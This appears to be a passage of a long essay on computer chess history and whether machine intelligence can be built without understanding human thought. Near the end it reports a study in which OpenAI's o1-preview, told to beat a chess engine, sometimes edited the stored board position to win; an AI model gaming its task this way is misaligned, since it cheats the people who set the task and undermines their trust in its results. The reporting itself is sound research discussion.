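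Berliner was a rival, and his article is openly hostile. But he also called Botvinnik's 1970 book magnificent and said it had influenced his own chess programs, and the lack of published games is documented. Frederic Friedel (2020) described a trap he and Belle's creator, Ken Thompson, set when they visited the team in 1982. They showed the programmers a famous queen sacrifice, but Friedel had removed a pawn so that the sacrifice lost the game. Botvinnik noticed, but his programmers worked through the position on paper and announced that Pioneer would find the sacrifice in under two minutes. Friedel was recalling this 38 years later, but his story supports Berliner's charge.

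Berliner himself worked on programs that played in a human style, but he also explained why the approach was so difficult. He estimated that in one of Botvinnik's examples, a program would need about 20 pages of specially written knowledge to judge the position correctly without search. Looking at about 20 more positions would probably have settled it. Chess contains thousands of such cases, so searching usually takes less work than writing a rule for each one.

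The Novag Constellation, a chess computer sold in the 1980s, used a version of Botvinnik's method for listing moves quickly, which came from Pioneer. Botvinnik understood chess as well as almost anyone alive, but he could not put enough of that understanding into rules a computer could use. This does not show that nobody can build a program that plays like a master.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero's builders at DeepMind avoided that problem by not writing down any chess strategy. They gave the program the rules, a neural network with random connection strengths and a procedure for improving the network through self-play, in which the program learns from games against itself. David Silver and colleagues described AlphaZero in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018).

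For each position, the network gives every legal move a probability of being worth playing and predicts the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A method called Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to decide which moves to explore. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls how strange this kind of search seemed to programmers in 2006, because they had learned to examine every move and it deliberately missed some. At each step, AlphaZero follows the move with the highest value of

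average result so far + c × probability × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

The constant c sets how strongly the program favours moves it has rarely tried. Suppose c is 1 and the program has explored a position 100 times. Move X has an average result of 0.20, a probability of 0.5 and 60 visits, so its score is 0.20 + 0.5 × 10 ÷ 61, or about 0.28. Move Y has a lower average, 0.10, and a lower probability, 0.3, but only 9 visits, so its score is 0.10 + 0.3 × 10 ÷ 10, or 0.40. The program explores Y next. If Y keeps producing poor results, its score falls and the search returns to X.

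During training, AlphaZero explored each position 800 times in this way and then favoured the moves it had visited most. Training adjusted the network to bring its probabilities closer to each move's share of the visits, and its predictions closer to the results of the games. Search usually chooses better moves than the network alone, so the network improved by imitating it, and the improved network made the search better in turn.

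AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games. It overtook Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, after about four hours. These times understate the computation involved, because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games. One such processor would have needed about five years to generate them.

AlphaZero played Stockfish in a match of 1,000 games, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. People had complained about the conditions of an earlier match, which included a fixed minute per move and little memory for Stockfish. For the longer match, DeepMind used tournament-style time limits.

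Its builders needed to know how to design and train neural networks and combine them with search, but they didn't need opening theory, piece values or an account of how masters think. Most of their knowledge of networks and search came from earlier work on image recognition and Go.

### Stockfish and chess without search

Stockfish's developers responded in 2020 by adding a small neural network to evaluate positions, of a kind that Yu Nasu had designed for shogi, the Japanese form of chess. One move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program updates the affected sums instead of recalculating everything. This keeps it fast enough to score millions of positions a second on ordinary processors. The developers trained early versions on scores from Stockfish's own searches and later used games by Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaZero. In 2023 they removed the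 last of the handwritten evaluation.

Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, and people continue to propose improvements to the program. Volunteers lend their computers to test each proposal, often over tens of thousands of games, and the developers generally keep the changes that improve its results. A change can therefore enter the program before anyone can explain why it helps.

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the scores Stockfish gives to chess moves. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second scoring each legal move. This produced about 15 billion scores and would have taken a single machine about 24 years. To play, the transformer scores each legal move once and picks the one with the highest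 score, without exploring the replies.

The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level there, although Lichess ratings run higher than official ones. Against other programs its rating was only 2299. It could not detect repeated positions, because it received only the current board. When several moves were winning, it sometimes failed to make progress, so the researchers used Stockfish to choose between them. The transformer does no search of its own during most of a game, but its skill comes from the searches Stockfish did beforehand.

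Later work has reduced the computation such networks need and has also brought search back. Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers reported in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) that they matched Ruoss's results with about a thirtieth of the computation by representing the board better. John Schultz and colleagues at DeepMind trained language models to track a game and judge its positions, then had them search without help from a chess program. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2025) reported that they played at grandmaster level while considering about as many moves per decision as a human grandmaster. That is close to the small search de Groot observed, but the team did not use his account of how masters achieve it.

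### What the builders understood

All these builders knew the rules of chess, but they differed in what else they knew.

| System | Human chess thinking | Chess strategy | Why the finished program chooses its moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's design | Knew of de Groot's work but chose not to copy masters | Textbook principles | Could trace any move, given enough time |
| Pioneer | Had a theory that never produced a working player | A former world champion's knowledge | Intended every move to have a stated goal |
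| Deep Blue | Did not need it | Books, master games and grandmasters' advice | Could trace rules and faults, but not billions of positions |
| AlphaZero | Did not need it | Did not need it | Could inspect the search, but not easily explain the network's scores |
| Current Stockfish | Did not need it | Needed much less after 2023 | Could inspect the search, but not easily explain the network's scores |
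| Ruoss's transformer | Did not need it | Took it from Stockfish's scores | Had only the network's scores to go on |

Builders didn't need to understand how humans think about chess, since the only project in the table that depended on a theory of it never produced a competitive player. Knowledge of chess strategy was more useful. Deep Blue's team needed a great deal of it, and engineers could do without it only once they could train networks to judge positions.

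The builders of the later programs understood less about why their machines chose particular moves, because the programs had learned how to evaluate positions. Greater strength did not always require learned evaluation, however. Deep Fritz was probably stronger than Deep Blue, and it still used evaluation rules written by people.

General principles of learning are harder to place in the table. AlphaZero's builders knew a procedure that worked and had good reasons to expect that it would, but they had no theory that could have predicted how strong the program would become. Plaat attributes the best-known advances in game-playing programs, from Deep Blue to AlphaGo, to experiment and engineering, and says a comprehensive theory of this kind of learning has yet to be developed.

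## Does chess show that intelligence can be built without being understood?

Chess programmers beat the best human players without a theory of how those players think. Some people conclude that engineers could master other intellectual work in the same way, and eventually all of it. The discussions around Kruel's interviews contain only pieces of this argument, so the full version below is a reconstruction:

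1. Playing chess well takes intelligence.
2. Engineers built machines that play chess better than anyone, without a theory of how people play it.
3. So engineers can master at least one kind of intelligent work without understanding how people do it.
4. Other intelligent work resembles chess in the ways that made this possible.
5. So engineers can probably master the rest too, and build human-level machine intelligence without first understanding human intelligence.

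A reader commenting on Michael Littman's interview came closest to stating it directly, writing that chess had turned out not to require human-level intelligence as Littman understood it, and that destroying the world might not either. This version needs fewer premises because it does not assume that the machine has general ability. A machine good enough at physics and engineering could be dangerous even if it could not talk, and the reader thought those subjects easier to formalise than many other things people do.

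One of the reader's examples was protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids takes the shape that determines what it does in a cell. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could. It had learned from roughly 170,000 known structures, although nobody had fully worked out how a chain folds. So the reader was right that a narrow system could master a hard scientific problem. The reader also expected a machine with this skill to develop nanotechnology faster than people could, and that has not happened. Someone still has to decide what to build, make it and find out whether it works. A machine that set out to do harm would also have to deal with people's reactions, and it could not rehearse the real attack millions of times.

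### What people expected chess to reveal

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first chess programs, put premise 1 in its strongest form. In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), they wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". (The historian Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, credits the line to a 1973 article by Simon and Chase, but it was already in the 1958 paper.)

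Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* records his 1957 prediction that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty. Simon's own program had tried to imitate a grandmaster's thinking. In a February 1996 New York Times report, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, he admitted that he had not foreseen that brute force would bring computers level with people. He still called what Deep Blue did thinking, because it combined fast calculation with a sophisticated way of judging positions.

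Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had been just as confident that skill at chess could not be separated from general intelligence. In his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he predicted that no program that could only play chess would beat everyone at it. He thought a program that strong would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He believed this because he thought real intelligence depends on being able to "jump out of the system", to step back from a task and look at it as a whole. He had also been persuaded by Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and strong player, who argued that programs without a master's grasp of patterns and abstract concepts would never play as well as the best humans.

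By February 1996 Hofstadter had changed his mind about chess. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told the reporter. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis noted that Deep Blue could not say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. But Davis thought Hofstadter had been right about the value of stepping back, because Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses that way and won the 1996 match. After Deep Blue won the rematch a year later, stepping back no longer looked necessary for winning at chess, though it might still be necessary for much else.

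Hofstadter later drew a different lesson. In a 2023 interview excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he counted Kasparov's defeat as an early case of machines reaching a supposedly unreachable goal. Go, translation and writing poetry had followed, and he now wondered whether the human mind was less complex than he had imagined. Both reactions are reasonable, given when he had them. When a machine succeeds at one prized task, the simplest explanation is that the task was easier than it looked, but that explanation becomes less convincing as machines succeed at more unrelated tasks.

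Shannon anticipated this choice in his 1950 paper, where he wrote that if a machine played chess well, people would have to either admit that machines could think or narrow what they meant by thinking. Either answer is a problem for the argument. If chess does not require intelligence, premise 1 is false, and Deep Blue is not an example of building intelligence. If Deep Blue had some intelligence, premise 1 stands, but the intelligence its engineers built was extremely narrow.

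In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1997) called the chess computer a "little bit" intelligent. He rejected the common complaint that it only searched blindly. He argued that any explanation of intelligence would have to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, just as no single neuron is intelligent.

The argument can also be made without Shannon's choice if Premise 1 is only that chess is work people need intelligence to do well. The conclusion is then about which work machines can take over, regardless of whether they deserve to be called intelligent. People who worry about jobs or dangerous inventions mostly care about this conclusion.

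### Dreyfus's doubts

In *Alchemy and AI* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the early optimism about AI. He argued that experts mainly size up a situation and respond, rather than searching through possibilities or following rules, and that they rely on a background sense of what matters that nobody could write down in full. He mocked the state of computer chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He protested that he had never said computers would not be able to play chess.

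Dreyfus held that human experts rely on a background sense and that machines would have to find some equivalent of it. In chess, his claim about people has held up fairly well, since psychologists found that masters depend heavily on recognising familiar patterns, though they also search. But machines turned out not to need an equivalent of this background sense to play chess well.

But chess may be an unusually poor test of whether intelligence can be built without being understood. The rules settle which facts are relevant, so a program needs only the positions of the pieces and a little of the game's history. A doctor or a manager often has to work out which facts matter before doing anything else, and Dreyfus thought machines would fail at this.

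### A contest instead of an experiment

Ensmenger traces the comparison between chess and fruit flies to Alexander Kronrod, a Russian mathematician who in 1965 had to justify the expensive computer time he was using for chess. Kronrod called chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists used to study inheritance. Fruit flies are simple and breed quickly, and what geneticists learned from them applied to other animals.

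John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, liked the comparison but thought his colleagues had wasted the opportunity. In a draft, McCarthy (1989) complained that chess programming had become more like a sport and a business than a science. The month after Deep Blue's victory, he wrote in *AI as Sport* (1997) that it was as if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. They would have learned some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

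He named three habits of human players that programmers had dropped or never managed to reproduce:

- People consider only promising moves, as early programs did too.
- People reject a move when they have already seen a similar one fail in a similar position. An early Soviet program could do this, whereas later ones rejected the same moves millions of times.
- People divide the board into parts, such as the two wings, and think about each before considering how they interact. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, he thought, but programs of the time could not have searched it deeply.

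Go provided a test of McCarthy's claim about harder problems. He wrote that Go programs were weak because the game absolutely requires a player to divide the board, and nobody knew how to make computers do this well. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Its builders trained networks on human games and self-play and combined the networks with search, without having worked out how to divide the board. The networks may have learned to do something like this, but nobody had to understand how before building AlphaGo.

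He was also too pessimistic about competition, since programmers who wanted to win later went back to selective search.

Still, programs built to win games can have surprising gaps. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games by surrounding a large ring of KataGo's stones, which KataGo failed to defend in time. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15.

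Stockfish has a similar weakness in "fortresses", positions where one side has extra pieces but cannot break through. Even a beginner can see that some of these are draws, but Stockfish scores them as wins for the side with more pieces until its search reaches the rule that ends the game after fifty moves without progress. Its developers could probably correct this, but such positions are rare, and special code for them has not won enough extra games to justify the added complexity.

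Writing in 2011, mainly about the 1970s, Ensmenger concludes, much as McCarthy did, that computer chess produced little fundamental theory. After AlphaZero, Kasparov wrote that chess still had a role as a laboratory of cognition. Both can be right, because the programs that dominated when Ensmenger wrote contained little beyond what their programmers had put there, while a program that has taught itself the game may contain ideas that people can study.

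### What nobody understood, and what the engineers did

Premise 2, that the engineers had no theory of how people play, is true. But Deep Blue's builders did understand what they were building, although people often shorten the premise to the claim that they didn't. They wrote the machine's rules for judging positions and chose its search method, which relied on a mathematical account of two-player games that Ernst Zermelo and John von Neumann had worked out decades earlier. That account guarantees that minimax picks the best move if the scores it starts from are correct, and in this respect the engineers understood chess better than most masters did.

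McDermott pointed out that a log of Deep Blue's calculations made perfect sense to chess masters. He thought this was why IBM refused to give Kasparov the logs during the match, because that would have been like letting him bug the room where his opponents discussed strategy.

We know less about how human players choose their moves. When people told McDermott that grandmasters do not examine 200 million sequences of moves a second, he asked how they knew. They usually answered that grandmasters are not aware of doing so, but people are unaware of almost everything their brains do. McDermott agreed that grandmasters probably do not search as Deep Blue did. He suggested that much of their skill might come from comparing a position with 10,000 others they have studied, which would look just as mechanical if a computer did it openly. Nobody knows how much computing a brain does when a good move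 comes to mind, which also weakens McCarthy's remark that Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player.

Deep Blue is therefore a good example of engineers matching a human ability without understanding how people do it. AlphaZero is a better example than Deep Blue of engineers building something they cannot explain, because its network judges positions in ways no person chose. Geoffrey Hinton said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that making computers good at chess had meant giving them intuition, and he seems to have had programs like AlphaZero in mind. His claim is historically wrong, because Deep Blue and Deep Fritz beat world champions with evaluation rules that people had written.

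Builders in other trades also understand their work at some levels and not others. One participant in an online discussion gave the example of a racing engine builder, who may know nothing of the quantum effects that explain how his metals behave. Most people would still rather drive his car than one designed by physicists. But he has to know a great deal about engines, just as Deep Blue's team had to know a great deal about search and chess.

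### The case that chess was a shortcut

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at chess is not evidence of broader intelligence in a machine. People take chess skill as a sign of intelligence because a person has to learn the game, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. A machine may have reached the same skill by a method that is useless for anything else. Researchers who reward only the result, however a system reaches it, should expect shortcuts. In Chollet's view, the intelligence belongs to the researchers who designed the chess program, and people mistakenly credit it to the program.

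Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. On this definition, builders can give a system skill through built-in knowledge or through practice. Deep Blue's team supplied chess knowledge, while AlphaZero's team had it practice on 44 million games. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for twenty years would play 73,000, about a six-hundredth as many. Specialists call this a difference in sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

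Chollet's definition is one choice among several. An employer who needs a job done may not care how much practice the machine had, provided someone else paid for it. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when a particular task is the only goal. It fails when people want a machine that can handle tasks its makers did not foresee. A machine as capable as a person across the range of mental work would have to handle such tasks.

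Melanie Mitchell, who studied under Hofstadter, makes a related objection. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a talk in which she lists five fallacies about progress in AI. The first is to assume that narrow and general systems lie on one continuum, so that a better chess computer must be a step towards the intelligence people use in everyday life. Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy and compared it to climbing a tree in the hope of reaching the moon. The second fallacy on Mitchell's list is to assume that what people find hard is also hard for machines. People find chess harder than common-sense reasoning, but computers mastered chess long before they could match young children at common-sense reasoning.

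The objection is strongest against the last step of the numbered argument. Even if engineers could build a machine for each task, they would not necessarily have one machine that could do them all. The US government's O*NET catalogue of occupations lists roughly 19,000 tasks, and Hsu's project took twelve years from its start in 1985 to the victory over Kasparov. If each task needed a similar effort, the whole list would take more than 200,000 team-years. Most of the tasks are surely easier than chess was. But the list keeps changing, and a general system would have to handle new tasks without a new team for each.

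### "The Bitter Lesson" and the replies to it

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of machines that learn from reward), gave the best-known answer to this objection in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and someone eventually does better with more computation. Chess is his first example. Researchers who had tried to use a human understanding of the game dismissed Deep Blue's search as brute force that would not work elsewhere. Sutton describes the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

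In speech recognition, for instance, researchers in the 1970s built systems programmed with knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that learned from recordings performed better, and large neural networks later improved on those methods.

This is a better argument than the one from chess alone because it rests on four fields instead of one. It is also a partial reply to Mitchell. Deep Blue could only play chess, but the methods behind chess machines have wider uses. Sutton thinks that two methods, search and learning, can keep improving as computing power grows, and both have proved useful well beyond board games. Progress in chess could therefore contribute to general ability through methods that engineers reuse, even though no chess program was becoming more general.

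Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work. In computer vision, people had designed networks that treat a cat on the left of a picture like a cat on the right, so the networks did not have to learn this. People also chose and labelled the training pictures. Max Welling, a machine learning researcher, argued in another reply that Sutton had left out data. A builder can leave nearly everything to learning when data is plentiful, but has to supply knowledge of the problem when data is scarce.

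Welling's reply matters most for the argument from chess, because chess programs can produce as much data as they need by playing themselves. Sutton also oversimplifies the history of computer chess. Deep Blue relied a good deal on books and grandmasters, and Stockfish kept some handwritten evaluation until 2023. He sets no date for his claim that computation will eventually work better than human knowledge, so any field where human knowledge still works best can be treated as one where this hasn't happened yet.

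Even if Sutton is entirely right, his lesson is about only one kind of understanding. He advises researchers to stop building in their ideas about how minds represent space, objects or other people, because the contents of minds are too complicated, but not to stop looking for general principles of learning, which he has spent his career studying. Nor does he think today's language models prove his point. He told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 interview that they rely too much on text written by people, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

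### Which work resembles chess?

Whether the argument works depends mostly on premise 4. In the 1996 newspaper report, the philosopher John Searle dismissed chess as mathematically trivial because both players have perfect information and every position has an optimal move. "It's not like football or war," he said. Chess was easier to master because it has perfect information, fixed rules and a clear result, and because practice takes few resources. The table compares chess with two other kinds of work.

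| | Chess | Formally checked proof | Running a school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Yes | Yes | For some things, such as exams and budgets |
| Full information | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clear result | Win, draw or loss | The checker accepts or rejects the proof | People disagree about what counts as success |
| Cheap practice | Tens of millions of games in a day | Millions of attempts, once someone has stated the problems formally | One school year at a time |

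In formally checked proof, a mathematician writes each step in a strict language such as Lean, and a program confirms that it follows from the earlier ones. If the argument from chess is sound, machines should do well at this without a theory of how mathematicians think, and in 2024 they did. DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and was trained on a very large number of formal problems. It solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. A companion program for geometry solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

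AlphaProof needed more help than AlphaZero, however. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours in total. A chess position offers about 35 moves, but the next step in a proof can introduce any expression, so the team needed a language model to propose likely steps. A checker can also confirm that a theorem is true without showing whether it was worth proving.

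Running a school has almost none of the advantages of chess. A head teacher may see forty school years in a career, and the effects of a decision may take ten years to appear. Engineers could let a machine practise in a simulated school, but the simulation would be useful only if it correctly modelled how pupils and teachers respond. To write it, they would need a good account of how children learn. So building a machine that learns this kind of work as AlphaZero learned chess would require the kind of understanding that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

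There are ways round this. In 2020 DeepMind described MuZero, which matched AlphaZero at chess without using the rules to look ahead. It learned from experience to predict the consequences of its moves. So builders don't have to give a program the rules, provided it still gets plenty of practice and a clear score. Language models get round the problem differently, by learning from what people have written about schools and everything else. They may show that machines can learn work with no clear rules or results, but that evidence is separate from chess, and the history of Deep Blue gave no reason to expect it.

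### How well language models play chess

If chess skill and general ability went together in machines as they tend to in people, the most general systems should play good chess. Ratings give a rough measure of chess skill. A casual player might be rated 1000, a good club player 1800 and a grandmaster 2500. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882, the human record, and the chess engine Stockfish is around 3700. Ratings from different groups of opponents are only loosely comparable.

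The first language model to play chess well was GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023. It was built to continue text rather than hold a conversation, so when people gave it the written record of a game, it supplied the next move. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated its rating at about 1750, although an illegal move ended roughly one game in six. Newer models trained for conversation did far worse. In late 2024 the blogger Dynomight had several of them play the chess engine Stockfish on its easiest setting, and they lost nearly every game, while the older model won.

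Models trained to reason through a problem before answering played somewhat better. In August 2025 Google's Kaggle held a knockout tournament for eight language models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final, and Carlsen, who was commentating, estimated o3's rating at about 1200 and Grok's at about 800. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 went out in the first round because it repeatedly failed to produce legal moves. Later that year, for *LLM CHESS* (2025), Sai Kolasani, Maxim Saplin and colleagues tested more than 50 models against an opponent that chose its moves at random, and many still failed to finish games or to win consistently.

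In February 2026 Google reported that its Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ranking on Kaggle's Game Arena. That ranking compares language models with each other, so it does not measure how well they would play against a strong club player. The models were also improving, so any figure for their strength goes out of date quickly.

Training on chess seems to explain these results better than general ability does. OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that GPT-4's training text included chess games, but only those between players rated 1800 or higher. In 2024 Adam Karvonen trained a network more than 3,000 times smaller than GPT-3 only on records of chess games, and it played at a rating of about 1300. That at least matched Carlsen's estimate for o3, although the network could not write a sentence. The language models that the DeepMind team trained to search reached grandmaster strength, so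 such networks are not inherently limited to weak play.

For machines, the link between chess and general ability is weak in both directions. Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do nothing except play chess. In the summer of 2025, the best language model in the Kaggle tournament played chess like a casual player, while OpenAI and Google both announced language models that had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Hofstadter imagined a program that would rather discuss poetry than play chess, and language models could discuss poetry at length long before they could play chess well.

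Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that people should expect such uneven profiles. Excelling at one kind of task does not justify assuming broad ability, and failing at a task that looks easy does not prove a lack of it. On this view, Deep Blue's victory was poor evidence that it had general intelligence, and illegal chess moves are poor evidence that language models lack it.

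A general system can also win at chess without being good at it. A language model that can operate a computer could run the chess program Stockfish and play its moves. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave several models access to a computer and told them to beat a strong chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that stored the position so that its opponent was losing. Hofstadter had thought that the best chess machines would be those that could step outside the game, but o1-preview did this even though it was too weak to win by playing normally.

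## Must the brain or human learning be understood first?

Engineers built machines that mastered chess without a theory of how people play it, but building a machine with much broader abilities may require understanding how people think. Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that software with such abilities "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". They were replying to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and, by about 2045, to be improving so quickly that nobody can foresee what follows. He calls this the singularity.

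### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves accepted that computers would get faster but doubted that the software would keep up. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three ways to get the software: working from a detailed scientific account of the brain, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. They argued that brain science advances irregularly and that each discovery tends to reveal a further layer of complication, which they called the complexity brake.

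Biologists have found that a brain cell's branches carry out many simple operations on signals before these reach the cell body. They had long thought that the whole cell performed only one. They also found that glial cells, which they had regarded as mere support, process signals too. Čevora (2019) describes these discoveries in *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, but thinks engineers have little to gain from modelling real neurons closely. He points out that networks with more realistic neurons have not worked better.

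AI Impacts judged that Allen and Greaves had given too little evidence to settle the matter. Slow progress and a long way to go do not rule out arrival by a particular date unless someone can measure both. In hindsight, Allen and Greaves's weakest claim was that AI research was unlikely to speed up, since neural networks began to transform the field a year after they wrote.

Kurzweil replied within days in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011). Engineers can build an artificial pancreas, he wrote, without simulating every part of every cell. They work out what one insulin-producing cell does and apply that to a large group of them. He thought the brain also repeats a limited number of patterns, because the genome is too small to describe every circuit separately. The genome's three billion letters hold about 800 million bytes, which he estimated would compress to about 50 million.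 Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes that estimate from an earlier dispute. Listing the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections at one byte each would take about two million times as much space as the compressed genome.

So genes must specify how a brain grows and learns rather than each of its connections, and those processes could be much simpler than the adult brain. But the biologist PZ Myers, Kurzweil's opponent in the earlier dispute, objected that a genome does nothing without a cell and an embryo around it, and that nobody can work out the brain's design from the DNA sequence. Kurzweil agreed with the last point.

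A short description can also take a very long time to understand. Steven Byrnes (2020), in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, gives the example of the "busy beaver" problem, which is to find how long a very simple program can run before it stops. When he wrote, nobody knew the answer for programs with only five states. An online group of mostly amateur mathematicians proved it in 2024, more than 60 years after Tibor Radó posed the problem. The size of the genome therefore limits how much there is to discover about the brain's inherited design, but gives little idea of how long the discovery will take.

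### Staying close to the human design

Richard Loosemore, another of Kruel's respondents, thought it almost impossible to build a safe, working machine with general intelligence unless its design stayed as close as possible to human cognition. He had argued in 2007 that minds are complex systems, whose simple parts interact to produce behaviour that nobody can predict from the parts alone. A designer therefore cannot calculate which parts will produce a desired behaviour. Since people are the only known example that works, he proposed starting from human psychology and testing variations on it.

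Loosemore expected quick progress. Asked when AI would be roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, he gave a 10% chance by 2015, 50% by 2020 and 90% by 2025. Allen and Greaves also thought the work should start from human cognition, but they doubted it would succeed by 2045. The belief that understanding must come first therefore implies no date without an estimate of how fast that understanding will come. Few researchers thought such a machine existed at the end of 2025, so Loosemore was probably wrong about the pace. Language models also weaken his case for modelling AI closely on people. Their developers could not calculate in advance which designs would work either, but they found good ones by building many and measuring the results. Loosemore could reply that he specified "safe", and that a machine can work well and still be hard to control.

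Peter Bentley made a narrower claim. He told Kruel that an artificial brain would resemble a human one only if it went through a very similar evolutionary history, billions of years long. Otherwise it might be a clever machine, but its intelligence would lie in areas that need not resemble ours. This makes evolution a prerequisite for resemblance, which an employer or a government may not care about. Bentley also overlooks that a machine trained on what people have written can pick up many human habits of thought without sharing the history that produced them.

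The most detailed account of what machines lacked compared with people came from cognitive science, in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016). The paper started from how little experience people need to learn. It compared a person with DeepMind's 2015 Atari program on *Frostbite*, a game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. The program trained on about 924 hours of play and the human tester on about two, yet the program scored less than a tenth as much.

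Lake and colleagues attributed people's speed to several abilities. Infants expect objects to persist and be solid, and people to have goals, so a child watching *Frostbite* can guess what the player is trying to do. People also explain what they see by building models of its causes. They combine familiar parts into new wholes, and learning one task helps them learn the next faster. Lake had already built some of these abilities into a program that learned handwritten characters as sequences of pen strokes. The program made slightly fewer mistakes than people at finding an unfamiliar character among 20 after seeing a single example of it.

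Machines have since become much quicker at learning Atari games. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues described EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that practised each of 26 games for the equivalent of two hours. Its median score was slightly above the human benchmark. It started without an infant's knowledge of objects or goals, but it did learn a model of each game and plan with it, which is one of the abilities on Lake's list. The comparison favours the human testers in one way, because they had spent decades learning about ice, jumping and falling before they played.

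Lake and colleagues were arguing about how to get human-like learning, and did not claim that all AI needs these abilities. They wrote that their article had little bearing on AI that takes no inspiration from people, and called that approach perfectly reasonable. Their argument supports a prerequisite for human-level machine intelligence only if such intelligence requires human-like learning.

### How much theory did the first aircraft need?

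Pat Hayes, who refused to name a milestone for Kruel, and Kenneth Ford had argued against imitation in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995). In their comparison of AI with the history of flight, inventors who copied birds failed, and an inventor who insisted on a machine that could pass for a bird would not have invented the aeroplane. A textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which Lake and colleagues quote, gives the usual version of the comparison, in which people learned to fly when the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds, used wind tunnels and learned about aerodynamics.

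The Wrights relied on a formula that earlier experimenters had handed down:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

The coefficient depends on the shape of the wing and its angle to the wind, and k is a constant for air. The Wrights' 1901 glider produced far less lift than the formula predicted. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, measured model wings of many shapes, and concluded that k was about 0.0033 rather than the accepted 0.005. Their 1903 aircraft had about 510 square feet of wing. At 30 miles an hour with a coefficient of 0.5, the formula gives 1,148 pounds of lift with the old value of k and 757 pounds with the corrected one, which was just enough for the aircraft and its pilot.

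The Wright brothers had no theory of why a wing produces lift. Wilhelm Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski worked out the mathematics for a wing's cross-section between 1902 and 1906, but the Wrights did not use it. Ludwig Prandtl published a practical theory of whole wings in 1918, after thousands of aircraft had fought in the First World War. The Wrights did learn from birds, however. Wilbur had watched buzzards twist their wingtips to keep their balance, and the brothers steered their aircraft by twisting its wings.

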